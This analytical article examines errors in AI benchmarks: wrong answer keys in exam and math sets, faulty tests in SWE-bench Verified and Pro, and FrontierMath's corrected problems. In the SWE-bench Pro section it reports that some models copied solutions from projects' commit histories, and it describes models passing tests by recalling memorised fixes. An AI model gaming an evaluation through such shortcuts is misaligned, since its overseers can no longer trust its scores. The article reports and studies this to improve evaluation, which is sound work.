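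Truong and colleagues also looked for correct answers that the grader had rejected. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Rejections like this can make an easy question look unsolvable. They estimate that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault when graded as on a public leaderboard, and that more than nine in ten of those faults were in the grading.

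### A suspect key in a rheumatology exam

Doctors in Spain take a national exam to enter specialist training, and the health ministry publishes the official answers. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, tested eight models on 172 rheumatology questions from the exam in Spanish and English. GPT-6 Sol's answers matched the official ones on 171 questions in both languages.

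The exception is a question from the 2011–2012 exam about the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The keyed answer is physical activity. GPT-6 Sol chose bisphosphonates, drugs that slow the loss of bone. GPT-6 Luna, Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Qwen3-8B did the same in both languages, and Laya did so in English. Madrid-García and colleagues think the key may no longer reflect current practice, in which case GPT-6 Sol made no mistakes.

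However, two weaker models, Clef (about 92% on the exam) and Gemma 4 12B (about 81%), matched the key by choosing physical activity, so the question is not among the items that no model solved. Checking only those items for wrong keys would have missed it. The items on which the strongest model disagrees with the key are a better place to look.

The number of models that chose bisphosphonates makes the case against the answer key look stronger than it is. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both come from OpenAI, Microsoft developed Microsoft-Decision-1 from a Qwen model, and Laya scored no better than chance on the exam. The six models may therefore count as only about three independent answers. With reasoning turned on, GPT-6 Sol also gave 170 of its 172 answers a probability of at least 90%, and all 170 matched the key. Its answer to the hip fracture question was one of the two below 90%.

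The exam also contains a question that the ministry had declared invalid, which Madrid-García and colleagues gave to the models but did not score. Over three runs in each language, it was the only question on which GPT-6 Sol with reasoning changed its answer. This is only one case, but it suggests that when a model that usually repeats its answers changes one, the question may be faulty.

### When strong models agree against the key

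Vendrow and colleagues expected wrong answer keys and badly written questions to produce different patterns in models' answers. If the key is wrong, good models should often reject it and give the right answer. If the question is badly written, they should disagree. But models guessing at a very hard question will also disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is unclear.

Agreement on one "wrong" answer is better evidence of a faulty key, but models often share real mistakes too, as the correlated errors in the previous section showed. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Let π be the share of keys in the benchmark that are wrong. Let *s* be the chance that strong models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and *t* the chance that they agree on another answer when the key is right. Among the questions where they agree against the key, the share with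 a wrong key is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*t*).

The table gives three examples with *s* = 90%. The first two use MMLU's estimated share of wrong keys, and the values of *t* are made up.

| Wrong keys in the benchmark (π) | Shared mistakes on sound questions (*t*) | Wrong keys among the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 3% | 30% |
| 1.4% | 0.3% | 81% |
| 20% | 3% | 88% |

So when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the models rarely share mistakes or if the benchmark has many wrong keys. As models improve, *t* should fall, making such agreement stronger evidence against the key.

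*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tests whether agreement among models on a non-keyed answer indicates a wrong key in cybersecurity benchmarks. It flags 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models chose the same non-keyed option. GPT-5.4, with access to a search engine, checked 998 of them against authoritative sources. It found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. In the rest, both answers were wrong or the sources didn't settle the question. People reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46. On these benchmarks, agreement against the key was more often a shared mistake than evidence of a wrong key, though requiring a larger share of the models to agree might identify wrong keys more reliably.

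*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) finds the opposite for labels that mark whether a summary contains unsupported claims. When two models agreed with each other against the label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another. These labels depend on judgement, so more of them may be wrong. There are also only two possible labels, so any two models that reject the official one must agree.

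The same is true of a Winograd question that Vendrow and colleagues judged sound and kept. Someone regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it" got full of ink, and the models had to choose whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models they tested failed, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. There were only two options, so every model that failed chose the pen.

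The models' reasoning can help distinguish a shared mistake from a wrong answer key. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event in more than 85% of cases. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanation supported the key by putting the events in the correct order, but the model then gave the earlier event as its answer.

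It also matters which models agree. On a rheumatology question about temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head, Jev, Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 were all wrong with high confidence in both languages, while both GPT-6 models gave the keyed answer. If the pool had contained only the three weaker models, the answer key might have looked wrong.

### What an expert check adds

An expert can work out the answer independently and explain why the key differs. For the hip fracture question, a rheumatologist could judge whether the key was wrong from the start, has become outdated, or differs because the question is ambiguous, with one best answer for people with osteoporosis and another for everyone else. The models' votes can't distinguish these cases. A wrong or outdated key could be replaced, but an ambiguous question would need new wording.

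When models score near the top of a benchmark, such a check can take very little work. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests calculations used in medical physics, such as radiation shielding. Its four best models scored above 99% and had only nine answers marked wrong between them. Five contained real errors. The other four followed the official shielding report where the benchmark's questions depart from it or leave a factor unspecified. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong were due to problems with the benchmark, which could not be seen from the scores alone.

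Faults can be far more common in other medical benchmarks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations based on patient notes. Five automated reviewers examined each of its 1,047 test questions, and at least four of the five found the answer key suspicious for 279 questions (26.6%). Physicians agreed in all seven of the cases they first reviewed, but a sample this small is also compatible with physicians agreeing only two thirds of the time.

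Even so, the flagged keys cast doubt on one of the unions in the second section. Fowler and colleagues gave 21 models ten answers each on a MedCalc benchmark, and at least one answer matched the key on 96.6% of the questions. If they used the audited keys, and most of the flagged keys are wrong, then models got credit for many wrong answers. This is quite possible, because many clinical scores are small whole numbers, which are easy to match by chance, and a model can make the same mistake as whoever produced the key.

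The evidence from MMLU suggests that automatic checks cannot yet replace experts. Gema and colleagues asked models from 2024 to find the faults that their experts had marked. The best, Claude 3 Opus with access to reference texts, scored only 42 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of flagged questions that were actually faulty. Today's models would probably do better. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried an indirect test in which they replaced the wrong options with city names. If a model still answers incorrectly, the question may be faulty. Their signals caught between two and four of the nine known faults in 373 MMLU questions, so they recommend the method only for choosing which questions people should read first.

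In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the expert saw the question, the answer key, the model's answer, and the grader's verdict with its reason, and could flag a key that looked wrong. This lets the expert check the grader and the key together. But an expert who has already seen the key and a verdict may be inclined to accept them, so it would be safer to ask for the expert's own answer first.

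Experts also disagree with each other and make mistakes. When three MMLU-Redux annotators checked the same questions, they agreed almost completely on which ones were faulty in formal logic (Cohen's kappa of 1.0) and college chemistry (0.95), but less in virology (0.67). Vendrow and colleagues later compared their own work with MMLU-Redux on 100 high school mathematics questions and differed on one. An MMLU-Redux expert had marked a correct answer key as wrong, the only fault MMLU-Redux had recorded in that subject.

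## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: tests that reject correct code

Many different programs can do the same job, so coding benchmarks grade a program by running tests on it. The tests may reject a program that works or accept one that doesn't. An expert can't fix such a mistake by replacing a single keyed answer, as they could for most exam questions.

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, takes its items from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. Each item starts from a GitHub issue, a bug report or change request that the project's developers later resolved. The developers' fix comes with tests, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they check that the problem is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else has broken. A model gets the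 issue text and the old code and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if every test passes.

The developers wrote these tests for their own fix, so the tests can depend on function names and other changes that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI tried to remove the items where this made the grading unfair. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench items, and OpenAI released 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most are small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of them within an hour.

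### Too strict, too broad or too weak

Some faulty tests got through the review. One item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires class diagrams that show the type of each value, and its test is too strict. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions that function. If a model writes code that draws correct diagrams but gives the function another name, the test file crashes and the model gets no credit.

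An item from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too broad. It concerns a function that solves *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*) but omitted the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. The developers fixed this together with two other issues in the same function, and their tests cover all three, but the item's description mentions only the missing solution. OpenAI saw models fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

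Weak tests have the opposite effect. In the later benchmark SWE-bench Pro, one item from the forum software NodeBB is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a program that requires one can pass. This example comes from the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, whose author used Claude to audit 100 random items.

The same post describes a test that a model can pass only by reproducing a bug. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, "is not one of" once behaved exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. The test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and it expects the answer "false" even though 3 is not in the list.

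### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault any engineer reported.

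Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the items and too broad in 18.8%, and the other 5.1% had other problems. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model would then have been 2.7 points, or about 14 items, below the ceiling, and faulty items would explain most of its failures.

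But OpenAI called the faulty items "extremely difficult or impossible", so models could still solve some of them. A model can pass the Pylint item if it happens to choose the right name. Since OpenAI selected items that o3 did not solve consistently, o3 may have solved some of the 82 in a few of its runs.

Later scores show that a single model can pass most of the 82 items that OpenAI had judged close to impossible. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% on Verified, Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 418 other items, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82, or nearly three quarters, to score 95.5%.

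### Why failed items can't give the error rate

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 items, which OpenAI picked because a strong model had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct code are one cause of such trouble, so they should be much more common among the 138 than among the other 362, which o3 solved reliably.

If the engineers' verdicts are correct, the error rate of the whole set is at least 16.4%, because that figure counts every item outside the audit as sound. Weak tests are most likely among those items, since a weak test makes an item easier to pass. Some of those items may also have strict tests that o3 passed because it guessed or remembered the right name. To estimate the overall rate, someone would have to audit a random sample of all 500 items.

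*UTBoost* (2025) shows that some incorrect code passed the original tests. It strengthened the tests and regraded the agents on the Verified leaderboard. Eight agents that had scored between 10% and 29% each lost 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was faulty. They took the five best submissions of the time, found 85 items that none of them solved, and inspected 40. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all the unsolved items, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for items that only one or two of the submissions solved, the figure rises to 10%.

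Chance alone doesn't explain the difference between 35% and OpenAI's 59.4%, because the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 40 runs from about 21% to 52%. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either. They describe their judgements as deliberately strict, and they counted an item as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes. The number of reviewers may matter more. At least six OpenAI engineers reviewed each item, and a report from any one of them led to a second check, so they were more likely to notice a fault that a single reader would miss. They may also have counted some harmless ambiguities as faults.

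Neither estimate gives a valid ceiling on the score. Even if only 5% of the items were faulty, a model that got no credit for them could score at most 95%, but Mythos 5 has scored 95.5%.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro has 731 public items, with longer tasks than Verified. The public items cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having estimated that about 30% of the public items were broken.

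The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 items. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project's code to see whether a model could have worked out details missing from the instructions. A researcher read the agents' findings and judged 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers formed an opinion on each item before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The 445 items that the filter passed got neither review.

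The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. If models got no credit for the broken 30% of items, none could score above 70%. Comparing the 80.3% score with this limit isn't quite fair, because some of the broken items have weak tests, which raise scores. The table leaves out the items with weak tests.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items | 27.4% | 34.1% |
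| Items whose main fault is weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken items | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score if the other broken items gave no credit | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The figures are approximate because the engineers often found several faults in one item. Still, 80.3% is above both limits. Even if a model solved every other item, it would need credit for at least 26 of the items in the third row by the agents' count, or 37 by the engineers', to reach that score. If it solved only 90% of the others, it would need credit for about half the items in that row.

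OpenAI probably undercounted weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that tests that barely check the requested behaviour were among the most common faults in its random sample. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't exist for items that every model passes. But the post relies on Claude's reading of the tests, and Claude may have called some adequate tests weak.

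### Guessed names and remembered fixes

A model can pass a strict test by using the same names as the original developers. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines such tests in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded programming tasks with 35 published runs. In 25 of the tasks, at least one test depends on a name or file path that nobody could reasonably infer from the description. The parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

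The agents still passed in about one run in five. They could hardly have done so without the hidden names. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases. Some agents may have guessed the names from a project's naming conventions, as an experienced developer might. Others may have seen the finished code in training, and a correctness table records both kinds of pass as solved.

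There is direct evidence of memory in results on Verified. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This is not necessarily a memory of the fix itself, because a human who had read Django's release notes might know the same thing. But someone without that knowledge could have written a good solution and failed the tests.

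OpenAI then looked for memorised fixes more widely. For each item in Verified, GPT-5 prompted three other models over up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorised content.

- GPT-5.2's chat version got an item number and part of the issue title. It reproduced the fix for a Django login problem, including the exact condition that the developers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted the developers' comment from the deleted code word for word.
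- Gemini 3 Flash got only an item number. It gave details of the issue and the corrected pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

GPT-5 had access to the correct fix while questioning the models, so it could have revealed parts of the fix in its questions. OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI published a few striking examples but not how many items each model remembered. A model that can recite a fix when asked may also solve the item without relying on memory.

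*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites another sign of memorisation. Given only the text of an issue, models named the file containing the bug 76% of the time on Verified but 53% on projects they had not seen. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the ten best agents did better on older items, which have been public for longer, and found no clear relation (correlation −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). This is weak evidence against memorisation because every item in Verified dates from 2023 or earlier, so recent models could have seen the newest fixes as easily as the oldest.

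Memorisation still occurs on Pro but seems to be less common. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorisation next to the Pro score. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a footnote saying that the company's checks flagged some problems in both Verified and Pro.

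An agent may also find the fix while it works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which are records of past changes. An agent that does this can match every hidden name without guessing or remembering it.

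### The union across submitted agents

The SWE-bench maintainers publish item-by-item results for the agents on their leaderboard, so anyone can calculate the union. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions to Verified from 2023 to 2025. Each submission combines a model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files, edit code and run commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 items, depending on the scaffold. A union of submissions therefore reflects differences between scaffolds as well as between models.

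| Submissions combined | Items solved at least once | Union accuracy | Never-solved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 396 | 79.2% | 104 |
| Top 2 | 414 | 82.8% | 86 |
| Top 5 | 440 | 88.0% | 60 |
| Top 10 | 449 | 89.8% | 51 |
| Top 20 | 459 | 91.8% | 41 |
| Top 50 | 465 | 93.0% | 35 |
| All 134 | 468 to 470 | 93.6% to 94.0% | 30 to 32 |

The last row is a range because Liu and colleagues report only that the submissions' results differed on 468 items. On each of the other 32, either every submission succeeded or none did. The weakest submission solved only two items, so at most two of the 32 can be items that every submission solved.

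These counts provide another check on OpenAI's audit. Even if all of the never-solved items were among the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, some agent would still have passed at least 50 of the 82. The union of all submissions is also about ten points above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%.

The leading agents mostly solve the same items. The top two each solved 396, with 378 in common, so each added only 18 to the other. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared about 314 and solved about 478 between them. Among the 16 best submissions, the stronger agent in a typical pair solved 93.5% of what the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is little complementarity to exploit.

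That is true of the top two, but less so of larger pools. The top ten together solved 53 of the 104 items that the best submission missed. Each submission has only one recorded result per item, so some of the 53 may be lucky passes. The hidden tests also determine which fixes count, and a programmer choosing among ten proposed fixes to a new bug wouldn't have those tests.

Liu and colleagues argue that faulty tests are not the main reason the top ten agents all failed on the same 51 items. They use the time estimates that the reviewers made in 2024, before most of these agents existed, and by those estimates the unsolved items tend to be harder. The reviewers rated 49% of the 285 items that all ten agents solved as fixes of less than 15 minutes, compared with only 14% of the 51 that none solved. They rated a third of those 51 as taking more than an hour.

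But an item can be both hard and faulty. A larger repair usually adds more functions and changes more behaviour, so the developers' tests can depend on more unstated details. Outsiders can't check how much the 51 items overlap with OpenAI's 82 because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual items.

Mythos 5 has since scored 95.5%, which corresponds to about 477 items, more than all 134 submissions solved between them. It must therefore have passed at least seven items that none of them had solved. The score doesn't show whether it did so by programming better, by guessing the names the developers chose or by remembering their fixes.

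## FrontierMath: a predicted ceiling and the errors found later

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated that the union of correct answers from the models of the time would stay below 70% of the problems, however often the models tried. Eight months later, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

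*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark of hundreds of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. A program checks the answers, which are mostly large integers or complicated expressions. Someone who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

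### What 127 runs solved

The study pooled 127 runs on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3. The best single run solved 29%. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, and all the runs together solved 57%, or 165 problems. The table shows how the number of solved problems grew for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web.

| Runs (N) | GPT-5, pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, pass@N | Gain from doubling |
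|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% (85 problems) | | 27% (80 problems) | |
| 2 | 35% (101) | 5.4 points | 34% (99) | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% (114) | 4.5 | 40% (117) | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% (123) | 3.3 | 45% (130) | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% (130) | 2.1 | 49% (142) | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% (134) | 1.5 | | |

These GPT-5 runs used ten times the usual limit of 100,000 tokens. Under the usual limit, GPT-5 had scored 25% and run out of tokens on 3% of the problems. A software bug also set the model to medium reasoning effort instead of the planned high, which may have lowered its score by a few points.

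Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N rises by the same amount with every doubling of N. If GPT-5 had kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, it would have solved every problem within about 9,000 runs. But each doubling added, on average, about one point less than the one before. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain half a point from the next doubling and nothing after that, so Epoch AI expected its pass@N to level off below 50%.

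We can check this against the last row of the table. The figures for fewer than 32 runs are presumably averages over many selections of runs. If GPT-5 solved a problem in only one of the 32 runs, a random half of the runs would miss it half the time, so it adds an average of half a problem to the gain between 16 and 32 runs. That gain was 1.5 percentage points, or about 4.4 problems, so GPT-5 can have solved at most eight problems exactly once. On average, the number of new problems solved in another 32 runs is no larger than the number solved exactly once in the first 32. GPT-5 would therefore probably have reached at most 142 problems, or 49%, in 64 runs.

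Epoch AI also drew ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved, and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. With the first 32 runs, that makes 132 failures per problem, so the success rate on any one of them could still be about 2%. Across all ten, the 1,000 new failures put the average chance of success below 0.3% per attempt, which shows that the answers are very hard to get right by luck.

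But ten problems are a small sample of the 125 that no run had solved. If 100 more attempts would have solved about 30 of the 125, a random ten would include none of those 30 about one time in 20. The experiment makes it unlikely that more attempts would solve a large number of the remaining problems, but it can't rule out a gain of ten points.

It also cannot exclude problems with very low success rates. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and would have an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row. The study would still count such a problem as within reach.

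### Most of the union came from repetition

Epoch AI sorted the 127 runs into six groups and counted the problems that only one group had solved.

| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 problems |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models, from regular testing | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Small experiments with three models | 6 | 33% | 0 |
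| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups. The overlap between the two strongest groups, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, can be calculated from the published counts. Together they solved all but 13 of the 165 problems, or 152. GPT-5 solved 134 and ChatGPT Agent solved 142, so they had 124 in common. ChatGPT Agent therefore solved 93% of the problems GPT-5 solved, whereas two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only about 66 problems.

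The union is 28 points above the best single run. Combining 32 GPT-5 runs accounts for 17 of those points, and all the other models add only 11. Comparing one run with the union of 127 runs therefore mostly measures how much a model's answers vary between runs, rather than how much different models complement each other.

The 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved are the main exception. Web search is a plausible reason, since no other model in the pool had it and some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result from the literature. But ChatGPT Agent also differs from the other models in other ways. Epoch AI planned to test whether search was the reason by giving GPT-5 the same tool.

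### How the estimate reached 70%

The predicted ceiling is the 57% already solved plus three guesses about what more runs would add.

| Step | Points added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the 127 runs | | 57% |
| More runs of GPT-5 | 1 | 58% |
| More runs of ChatGPT Agent | 6 | 64% |
| More runs of all the other models | 6 | 70% |

For the second guess, Epoch AI assumed that ChatGPT Agent's gains would keep shrinking, from 4 points to 3, 2 and 1. There was no such series for the other models, so Epoch AI assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent. Adding the three figures is only right if every future solution is to a different problem. The models had already solved many of the same problems, so this part of the estimate is probably generous.

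How the gains shrink is much less certain. ChatGPT Agent's four gains fit a fall of one point per doubling and a fall of 17% per doubling equally well. Under the first rule ChatGPT Agent would gain six more points in total, while under the second it would gain 10 more by its 256th run and 20 in the long run. The ceiling for the whole pool could then be far above 70%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true curve may keep rising very slowly without limit.

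Finally, Epoch AI divided the 30% of problems that the models would never solve into faulty and sound ones. When FrontierMath came out, an estimated 7% of its problems were faulty, and by October 2025 the known errors not yet corrected affected 2%. To be safe, Epoch AI assumed that 10% were faulty and counted all of them among the unsolved. That left 20% of the benchmark, or 58 problems, as sound problems that the models would not solve.

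### The review of 2026

The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its website that the automated review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably right.

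The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes, which affect 147 of the original 350 problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In Tiers 1 to 3, 43% of problems have errors, more than four times the share the forecast assumed. At launch, a second review of a random sample had found errors in only about 5% of problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical.

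Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes some repairs the group had already made in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, and regrading the stored answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and to GPT-5.2 in four settings. Another problem had an error in its statement, which made the stored answers unusable, so the group reran every model that had scored above 10% on the corrected problem. Only GPT-5.2 solved it, in two settings. One public problem also had an error in its statement, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

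Epoch AI counted a problem as wrong if the connection to the model kept failing. This affected 21 of 290 problems in one test of Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight of 48 in a test of Grok 4. Like the scattered grading mistakes on Omni-MATH, these failures should have little effect on the union of correct answers across a large pool of models.

### Scores before and after

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that in October 2025 the model held the record on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, with 29%, and scored 10% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. Tech Jack Solutions lists 52% for GPT-5.5 Pro, a figure from OpenAI. On the day version 2 came out, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 87%.

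| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | old | 29% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | old | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | old | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | old | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | version 2 | 87% | 88% |

The 87% score came from a newer model than the 52% score and from a repaired version of the test. Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board on version 2 while the models' ranking stayed similar, so the repairs account for part of the jump.

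That part could be large. If all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were among the 290 private ones, 162 of the private problems were sound. (The true number may be up to ten higher, because ten problems are public.) A perfect solver who got no credit for faulty problems would then have scored 56% on the old test, only four percentage points more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Under these extreme assumptions, GPT-5.5 Pro had already solved 93% of the sound problems.

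Models probably got credit for some faulty problems. The October 2025 union contains 165 problems, but only 162 problems are sound, so at least three in the union must be faulty if all the errors were in private problems.

### What the published totals allow

In October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems remained unsolved by any run, and up to 128 of the 290 were faulty. If *x* problems were both unsolved and faulty, then 125 − *x* were unsolved and sound. The overlap *x* could be as low as 0, because 125 and 128 add up to less than 290, or as high as 125, because the faulty group could be large enough to contain every unsolved problem.

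| Faulty problems among the 125 unsolved | Sound problems that no run had solved | Share of the 290 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 43% |
| 55, if errors were equally common among solved and unsolved problems | 70 | 24% |
| All 125 | 0 | 0% |

Errors usually make it harder to earn credit, so they should be more common among the unsolved problems. The number of unsolved problems without errors was therefore probably below 70, but the totals don't show how far below.

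The same uncertainty affects the 20% that the forecast placed out of reach. At the predicted ceiling of 70%, 87 problems would remain unsolved, and Epoch AI assumed that 29 of them were faulty. If errors were as common among these 87 as in the whole benchmark, about 38 would be faulty, and the sound problems left unsolved would make up 17% of the benchmark, close to the original 20%. If all 87 were faulty, no sound problem would be out of reach. The estimate therefore depends much more on how many of the unsolved problems were faulty than on how many errors the whole benchmark contained.

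Epoch AI does not appear to have published the overlap. Its list of mathematics publications, *AI in math*, includes no study of it. A table with one row per problem would be enough to show it without revealing the private problems. Each row would record whether any of the 127 runs had solved the problem and whether the review had changed it.

The totals for Tier 4 are more informative. By October 2025, models had solved nine of its 48 private problems, leaving 39 unsolved. The June review changed or removed 19 Tier 4 problems, and the January repairs had affected two, so at most 21 were faulty. At least 18 of the 39 unsolved problems were therefore sound, which means that the models of late 2025 failed on some research mathematics that had a correct, gradable answer.

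### What the forecast could predict

The forecast has held up as a prediction about the old test. The later single-run scores of 50% and 52% are below both the October union and the predicted ceiling. These scores don't test the forecast directly, because it concerned what the October models would solve with unlimited attempts, and nobody has run that many.

In the same study, Epoch AI cited another of its reports, which projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. On the old version of the test, GPT-5.5 Pro was 18 points short of that in the spring. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% less than three weeks before the end of June, so the projection was right about the date, but only on the corrected version.

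The forecast was weak evidence about the limits of the models' mathematical ability, because a faulty answer key produces the same flat curve as a problem the models can't solve. The extra attempts at ten unsolved problems have the same weakness. If errors were as common among the unsolved problems as elsewhere, about four of the ten would have been faulty, and GPT-5 could have kept trying those without ever earning credit. Reading its answers would have been an easy check. If most of the 132 attempts at a problem gave the same "wrong" answer, that would have been a reason to look at the key.

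### Reliability or new problems

Epoch AI proposed interpreting a new model's higher score by counting the problems it solved that no earlier run had solved. If there are many, the gain is a real advance in capability, and if there are none, the new model is only more reliable.

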